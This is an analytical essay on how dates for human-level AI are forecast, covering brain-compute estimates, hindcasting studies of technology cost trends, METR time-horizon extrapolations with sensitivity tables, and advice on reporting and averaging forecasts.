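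The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted synaptic events instead. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he assumed 10^16 events per second and 1,000 calculations per event, or 10^19 calculations per second. He thought 10^16 calculations per second would be enough for a program that reproduces what each brain region does without simulating its parts. Simulating the parts therefore takes a thousand times more computation, which moves the extrapolated date back 17 years at Epoch AI's doubling time.

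AI Impacts (2015) found published estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second, some of which it considered not credible even at first glance. Its own estimate, based on how fast computers and brains pass signals between their parts, was about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, uses a narrower range, from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25, with a median of 10^19. He argues that exponential growth makes errors here tolerable, because each factor of ten costs less than five years if computers double in speed every 18 months. But the range covers eleven and a half factors of ten, or 38.3 doublings:

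| Doubling time | Cost of a tenfold error | Width of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, as for METR's time horizon | 1 year | 11 years |
| 18 months | 5 years | 57 years |
| 1.7 years | 5.6 years | 65 years |
| 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 96 years |

More research on hardware trends can't narrow this range much. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the hardware requirements remain "radically uncertain", mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful simulation of the brain needs.

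### Dates that have come due

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, lists his own forecasts over three decades.

| Written | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
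| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Between the last two forecasts, Moravec raised the requirement tenfold by scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. He also cut the budget tenfold. Together these changes add 6.6 doublings, or ten years at the 18-month doubling time he gives for the 1980s. The forecast date hardly changed, because computing prices had started to fall faster.

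In the 1998 paper, Moravec predicted the same $1,000 machine for the 2020s. He reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s, and he thought the doubling time might shrink further. His later article *Rise of the Robots* describes Apple's 1999 iBook laptop, which did 500 million instructions per second and cost $1,600. Starting from that laptop, it takes 18.3 doublings to reach 10^14 instructions per second for $1,000, which would happen in 2018 if each doubling took 12 months, in 2027 at 18 months and in 2036 at two years.

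The hardware arrived about when Moravec predicted. His $1,000 is worth about $2,000 in 2025 money. By Epoch AI's figures, $2,000 spent on AI chips first bought 10^14 16-bit operations per second in early 2025. At the end of that year, it still bought about an eighth less than 10^14 32-bit operations per second. These are peak speeds for chips alone, at prices data centers pay, so a working personal computer would cost more. From the iBook to early 2025, computing speed per dollar doubled about every 17 months on average. The acceleration Moravec saw in the 1990s therefore did not last, and even this pace depends partly on replacing general-purpose instructions with low-precision arithmetic.

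Human-level AI did not arrive when the hardware did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model in February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of one hour and ran on much more expensive machines. Moravec had allowed for some delay. In *Rise of the Robots*, he kept the figure of 100 trillion instructions per second but expected robots to start rivaling human intelligence only by 2050.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was further off. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of that in 16-bit operations. If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy that much around the end of 2037. Kurzweil's requirement was 200 times Moravec's, which accounts for 13 years of the difference, and he also extrapolated a curve that grows faster than exponentially.

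#### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

In 2008, Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain on a computer. They calculated the computing requirement for each level of biological detail and the earliest year in which $1 million would meet it. They used doubling times of about 1.9 years for commodity computers and 1.1 years for supercomputers. The last column below extends Epoch AI's 2025 figures for 16-bit operations using Epoch's doubling time of 1.7 years.

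| What the simulation includes | Operations per second | Commodity trend, 2008 | Supercomputer trend, 2008 | From Epoch AI's 2025 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | By 2016 |
| Individual neurons that fire | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2032 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2054 |
| Chemical substances in each neuron | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2071 |
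| Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 | 2100 |

With the newer figures, every date falls between the two that Sandberg and Bostrom gave. The choice of growth rate moves the date by 56 years for the most detailed level and by 15 for the simplest. The choice of level matters more. According to AI Impacts, the experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop found 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 most plausible, and the dates for these in the last column span 39 years.

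#### What happened at each level

If cost is ignored, computers reached many of the proposed levels long ago. The first five machines below passed their levels in 64-bit operations on a standard test, and the last passed its level in peak 16-bit operations.

| Operations per second | Proposed as the brain's power by | Machine | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | Moravec, 1974 | ASCI Red | 1996 |
| 10^13 | Moravec, mid-1980s | Earth Simulator | 2002 |
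| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998 | Blue Gene/L | 2005 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, for function only | K computer | 2011 |
| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom, for firing neurons | Frontier | 2022 |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil, for a full simulation | NVIDIA's Eos | 2023 |

None of these machines ran a human-level AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that emulating a human brain would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, and Eos had 10,752. Yet the experts the paper cites expect a human brain emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and then generally one that runs for a few seconds. We don't yet know enough about the brain to emulate it, and someone would first have to slice and scan one and find out how its parts behave.

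Estimates of the brain's computing power leave out the training that AI needs if it doesn't copy the brain. Moravec expected developers to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside them. At a doubling time of 1.7 years, a thousandfold higher requirement adds 17 years to the extrapolated date, unless developers spend more, as they have.

The older dispute is whether hardware was the obstacle at all. Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, considered the computers of the 1970s fast enough and thought AI needed theoretical breakthroughs instead. The record doesn't fully support either view, since computers passed Moravec's level in 2005 without producing human-level AI, but progress since 2019 has used far more computing power than McCarthy thought necessary. A hardware date may still be a rough guide to when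 a method becomes affordable, but researchers also have to find the method.

### How well past technology forecasts did

Two groups of researchers have tested extrapolation on technologies whose later prices are known. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected prices and production figures for 62 technologies, from computer memory to beer, over 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a curve only to data from before a chosen past date and comparing its forecast with what happened.

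They compared six formulas. Two matter most here:

- Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall exponentially with time: cost = C × e^(−at).
- Wright's law makes cost fall with x, the total number of units produced so far: cost = C × x^(−w).

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Their forecasts are similar because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law becomes cost = C × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a = wg. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it, so a good fit to past data is not enough reason to choose a curve.

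The error in the logarithm of cost grew faster than linearly with the forecast horizon, with its square root rising by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

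A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when a forecast from one of the two laws was off, the other law's forecast was usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore little extra evidence that a forecast is right.

#### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond changed the assumption about errors. In a regression, a year with unusually low prices has no effect on later years, because prices return to the line. In a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

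y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change, called the drift, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks accumulate, and the forecast starts from the latest price instead of from a fitted line. If the forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

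The τ term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated drift and dominates in forecasts far into the future. The fraction accounts for the uncertainty in K.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts, each based on only five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. The model matched the observed errors once Farmer and Lafond let each shock partly carry over into the next year.

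Dividing the error in y by the drift gives a rough error in the crossover date. For the cost of a transistor, μ is −0.50 and K is 0.24. Without the carry-over, the formula gives these typical errors:

| Years ahead | Error with 5 yearly changes | Error with 37 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 5 | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 3.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 20 | 6.8 years | 2.7 years |

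The carry-over of random shocks from one year to the next raises forecast errors by roughly 40%. For these technologies, longer fitting windows consistently gave smaller errors in the hindcasts, at least up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond could test well. For METR's time horizons, however, the trend from 2024 has so far predicted later models better than the trend from 2019.

Farmer and Lafond's results are probably somewhat too favorable, because they dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for not clearly improving over their whole record. One of these was nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which technologies to leave out.

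### What carries over to AI capability

The distinction between temporary and permanent shocks applies to METR's chart. In the regression through five models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the date when horizons reach one working month had a standard error of 77 days. Treating the same five horizons as a random walk, with larger shocks over longer gaps between releases, leaves the date in December 2027 but raises the standard error to about 310 days.

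That is probably too pessimistic. More than 90% of the estimated variance comes from one step, when o3 doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon within 51 days. Some of that jump may be measurement error, which doesn't accumulate as real shocks do. But the regression is probably too optimistic, because a new training method such as reasoning shifts the level of all later models. Five models are too few to tell where between 77 and 310 days the right answer lies.

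Rapid growth doesn't protect a forecast from such shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster-falling costs also had larger shocks, with the size of the shocks, K, about three quarters of the drift. Because the two rise together, the error in years is similar for fast and slow technologies. The short doubling time of AI time horizons means that a mistake in the human reference level shifts the date only a little, but it may not make the date any more predictable. The fastest technology in the data was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved every ten months, so nobody has tested this pattern at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

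The link between Moore's and Wright's laws also applies to AI. Spending on AI has grown roughly exponentially along with capabilities, so past data are weak evidence of whether progress depends on time or on spending. Extrapolating from either gives the same date as long as spending keeps growing at the same rate. If investors cut back, extrapolating over time will give too early a date, even if the trend fitted every earlier model.

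Units are a greater difficulty. Farmer and Lafond describe the search for units that keep their meaning as a problem throughout technology forecasting. A kilowatt-hour is a good unit because it is the same in every decade, while a television set is a bad one because newer sets are so much better. Computer hardware falls in between, since an operation has a physical definition but has changed from 64 bits to 16 and fewer.

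Capability metrics are closer to the television set, because what counts as a "two-hour task" depends on which tasks METR chose and whom it timed, and METR has changed its suite twice since 2025. Nagy and colleagues accepted a technology only if it had kept a functional unit and had at least ten years of data without gaps. METR's record cannot meet the data requirement before 2029, more than a year after most of the trends in use today reach a task length of one working month.

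## Combining the choices in one table and reporting the result

A forecaster makes all these choices together, and their effects on the crossover date can add up or cancel out. For a fair comparison, every extrapolation should start from the same model on the same tasks. The table below starts from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. It is the newest model in METR's January 2026 table, with a horizon of 320 minutes at 50% success and about 42 minutes at 80%. The columns use METR's doubling times for three fitting windows.

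| Level | Success rate and curve | 89 days (since 2024) | 131 days (since 2023) | 196.5 days (since 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 50%, exponential | February 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| | 80%, exponential | October 2027 | September 2028 | February 2030 |
| | 50%, faster than exponential | November 2026 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| | 50%, straight line in minutes | 2073 | 2108 | 2231 |
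| One year (2,000 hours) | 50%, exponential | December 2027 | December 2028 | July 2030 |
| | 80%, exponential | September 2028 | January 2030 | January 2032 |
| | 50%, faster than exponential | May 2027 | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| | 50%, straight line in minutes | 2608 | 3046 | 4560 |

In the faster-than-exponential rows, the first doubling takes the time at the top of the column, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The straight lines join Claude Opus 4.5 to an early model in each window (GPT-4o, GPT-4 or GPT-2) and don't use the doubling times.

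Without the straight lines, the dates for a working month span just over three years, and those for a working year span almost five. Some very different assumptions give nearly the same date. Requiring 50% success with a 131-day doubling time gives September 2027, and requiring 80% with an 89-day doubling time gives October 2027. Two forecasters who published these dates would seem to agree, but their dates for a 125-year horizon would be 13 months apart.

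The effect of each choice also depends on the others. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the extrapolated date by 9 months in the first column, 13 in the second and 19 in the third.

The set of tasks matters too, especially for a short window. On METR's older suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes. Using these values would move the first date in the table from February to June 2027. The doubling time since 2019 was nearly the same on both suites, partly because METR kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

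### Which choices move the date most

The next table starts from the 50% horizon with a 131-day doubling time and changes one choice at a time. For the window, it compares the 2019 and 2024 starting years. The row for real research work uses the 33-fold gap that Naam estimated between horizons on benchmarks and on OpenAI's own tasks, and assumes the gap stays constant.

| Change | One month | One year | 125 years |
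|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in minutes instead of an exponential | 81 years | About 1,000 years | About 128,000 years |
| OpenAI's real research tasks instead of METR's | 22 months | 22 months | 22 months |
| Window from 2019 instead of 2024 | 18 months | 30 months | 55 months |
| Human reference level ten times higher | 14 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 13 months | 13 months | 13 months |
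| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 4 months | 11 months | 32 months |

The choice of scale moves the date most at every human reference level. The order of the other choices changes as the level rises. For a working month, the metric moves the date more than the window does, and the shape of the curve moves it least. Above about 380 hours, the window matters more than the metric, and for 125 years the shape of the curve ranks third.

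The reason is the number of doublings left, n, which is about 5 to reach a month, 8.6 to reach a year and 15.5 to reach 125 years. A level shift moves the date by the same amount whatever n is, while a change in the doubling time moves it in proportion to n. Making each doubling a small fraction d shorter than the last moves the date by roughly T × d × n(n − 1)/2, where T is the first doubling time. At first, this shift in the date grows almost with the square of n.

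Measurement errors follow the same rule. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the extrapolated date by five months whatever the target horizon. A 10% error in the doubling time would shift the date by only two months for a target horizon of one working month, but by nearly seven months for a target of 125 years.

Moss's dates in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* show the same reversal, though he refitted each curve to the data instead of starting them all from one model. Requiring 80% success on a randomly chosen task delays the exponential date by 25 months at both levels. Switching to the quadratic curve moves the 50% date by 10 months for the nearer level and 31 months for the further one, so the curve matters more than the success rate only for the further level.

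Moss's dates also show that the effects of these choices can't simply be added together. On the quadratic curve, the same 80% requirement delays the date by only 14 months for a one-month horizon and 12 months for a 125-year horizon, because the horizon is doubling faster by then.

### How to report a date

"AI will do month-long tasks by September 2027" leaves out almost everything that produced the date. A usable report gives the metric, the success rate, the human reference level, the curve and the fitting window, and then shows what happens when each one changes. For the September 2027 date, it could include this table:

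| Choice | Used in the forecast | Alternative | Another alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | METR's tasks, timed with hired testers | Experts ten times as fast: November 2028 | OpenAI's real tasks: June 2029 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80%, from 42 minutes: September 2028 | 80%, from 84 minutes: May 2028 |
| Human reference level | 167 hours | 40 hours: December 2026 | 2,000 hours: December 2028 |
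| Curve | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter: May 2027 | Each doubling 10% longer: January 2028 |
| Fitting window | Since 2023 | Since 2024: February 2027 | Since 2019: July 2028 |

The 84-minute figure accounts for Barry's finding that a different statistical model roughly doubles METR's 80% horizons. The table omits the linear trend in minutes because later AI models have already far exceeded it, and the report should include only alternatives that someone could still defend.

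The statistical error should have its own line. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which on its own puts the date between May 2027 and February 2028. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, 170 to 729 minutes, gives April 2027 to January 2028. If the two errors were independent, the combined interval would run from about February 2027 to March 2028.

The two errors probably aren't independent, because METR gets both intervals by resampling the same tasks. A sample of tasks that suits Claude Opus 4.5 lengthens its horizon and makes the trend steeper. If both errors were at their limits together, the date could be as early as January 2027 or as late as June 2028.

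Merging this statistical interval with the spread between choices would hide which uncertainty more data could reduce. Adding tasks and models would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't settle whether a forecast should require 50% or 80% success, which depends on what the forecast is for.

Finally, the report should name a result that would make the forecaster abandon the curve. Between the end of June 2026 and the end of June 2027, the horizon grows about sevenfold on the exponential with a 131-day doubling time, and about 14.5-fold on the accelerating curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. METR could estimate the actual growth by testing the best models from both dates on the same tasks. If the whole interval for that estimate is below 14.5, this accelerating curve is wrong. If the whole interval is above seven, the exponential is too slow. An estimate of tenfold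 growth with an interval wide enough to include both figures would rule out neither curve.

The fastest combination in the table, an accelerating curve with a first doubling of 89 days, can already be checked against data. It predicts a 167-hour horizon by late November 2026 and 66 hours for GPT-6 Astra in early September. The reported figure for Astra was about 40 hours, so the prediction is too high, but within METR's usual error of a factor of two.

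### Questions for a published date

The same choices give a reader a way to examine someone else's forecast:

- What exactly is supposed to happen by this date, and could an outsider tell that it had happened?
- What did the forecaster measure, and can other people check the data?
- Where is the human reference level, and has it changed since the forecaster's previous date?
- Which curve and fitting window does the date assume?
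- How far does the date move under another reasonable choice?
- Does the stated range cover statistical error, different choices, or the forecaster's overall judgment?
- Which result would count against the forecast before the date arrives?

If a forecaster gives a date without a human reference level, a reader can work out the level that the date implies. *METR Time Horizons* suggests a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, or early 2029. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon at that date would be about 23 working years with an 89-day doubling time, but two working months with a 196.5-day one. The post predicts that growth will slow from the faster rate, so the implied level depends heavily on when it slows.

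#### The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a good test case because Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) show much of their working in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of such a system arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

They define the event as roughly the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. This definition is clearer than "human-level AI", but the event is hard to observe because no company is likely to face that choice. Outsiders would have to infer which option a company would prefer from how it works.

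The forecast uses several methods instead of one trend:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much each ECI point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
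| Extrapolation of automation levels at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of how much staff say AI raises their productivity | Mid-2028 |

Showing the dates separately shows readers that the choice of method moves the date by well over a year. But the agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because some of the results share sources. The last method and the December 2027 date are both based on the staff's productivity estimates. Anthropic supplied both the automation levels and the partly redacted data behind METR's estimate.

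The central measurement is also rough. Lifland and colleagues turn METR's estimates for Anthropic into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3, and attributing 80% of the gain to AI, as METR does, gives 1.24 to 2.6. The lower value is hardly above the 1.2 that one version of Lifland and colleagues' model assumes for May 2026, so it would mean the speed-up has barely increased since then. Readers would need to see the forecast at both ends of this range.

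The February date deserves the most caution. Keeping only the simulated futures that match the new estimate is a legitimate way to update a model if the model is basically right. But the new estimate had less than a 4% chance even under the model's most aggressive version, which is also evidence that the model is wrong, and the remaining futures come from an extreme part of its range. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They looked for why the model had failed and reached no strong conclusion.

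The simpler extrapolations seem more useful here because a reader can see what each one assumes. Most of them leave out any further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late. The productivity method's date could also be too early because, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge, staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. If a second METR study found that AI's contribution was no larger than in autumn 2026, that would count against the forecast well before the end of 2027.

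### Averaging the curves or showing them separately

The case for averaging is that people making decisions usually need one probability. An employer deciding on a five-year training program can't plan around three curves at once. Reporting only one curve and its error interval would also make the forecast seem more certain than the evidence allows.

In one example, Moss averages the quadratic and power-law forecasts with equal weight. If human-level AI needs a 125-year horizon at 80% success on randomly chosen tasks, the quadratic gives a mean date of December 2030 and the power law gives September 2031. Their 95% intervals mostly overlap, so the combined mean of spring 2031 is a fair summary of both.

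Adding the exponential makes the average less informative. The exponential reaches the same level in August 2034, with an interval that starts in April 2033. Weighting the three curves equally gives a mean date in mid-2032, which is later than the date from either accelerating curve and earlier than the start of the exponential's interval.

Moss's fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches the target, and no number of years can stand for "never" in an average. A forecaster can average probabilities instead:

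P(by date t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + …

where each P is one curve's probability of reaching the level by that date, and the weights w add up to 1. If a curve that never reaches the level has a weight of 25%, the total can't rise above 75%. The median is then the date by which the other curves, taken together, give a two-thirds chance.

The result depends on the weights, which the data don't determine. One common formula makes each weight proportional to e raised to the curve's predictive score. Moss considered his curves too close to choose between, but under this formula the largest gap in their scores, about six points, would give one curve about 400 times the weight of another.

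The result also depends on whether the forecaster averages dates or growth rates. For a working year at 50% success, averaging the three exponential dates in the combined table gives February 2029. Averaging the three growth rates before calculating the date gives October 2028.

Separate forecasts for each trend are easier to learn from than a single compromise between them. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was a compromise between a slower and a faster trend, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 to the same date gives 22 hours with the 196.5-day doubling time, 45 hours with the 131-day doubling time and 122 hours with the 89-day doubling time.

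GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours almost four months before Cotra's deadline. This result was near the edge of the expected range in her combined forecast, and it was strong evidence against the slowest of the separate trends.

A forecaster can list each method's date and then give an overall judgment, as Lifland and colleagues do. The separate dates should come first, followed by the combined probability and its weights. A reader who gives the slowdown more weight can then recalculate the probability, and when a new model rules out one of the curves, the forecaster can set that curve's weight to zero without starting again.
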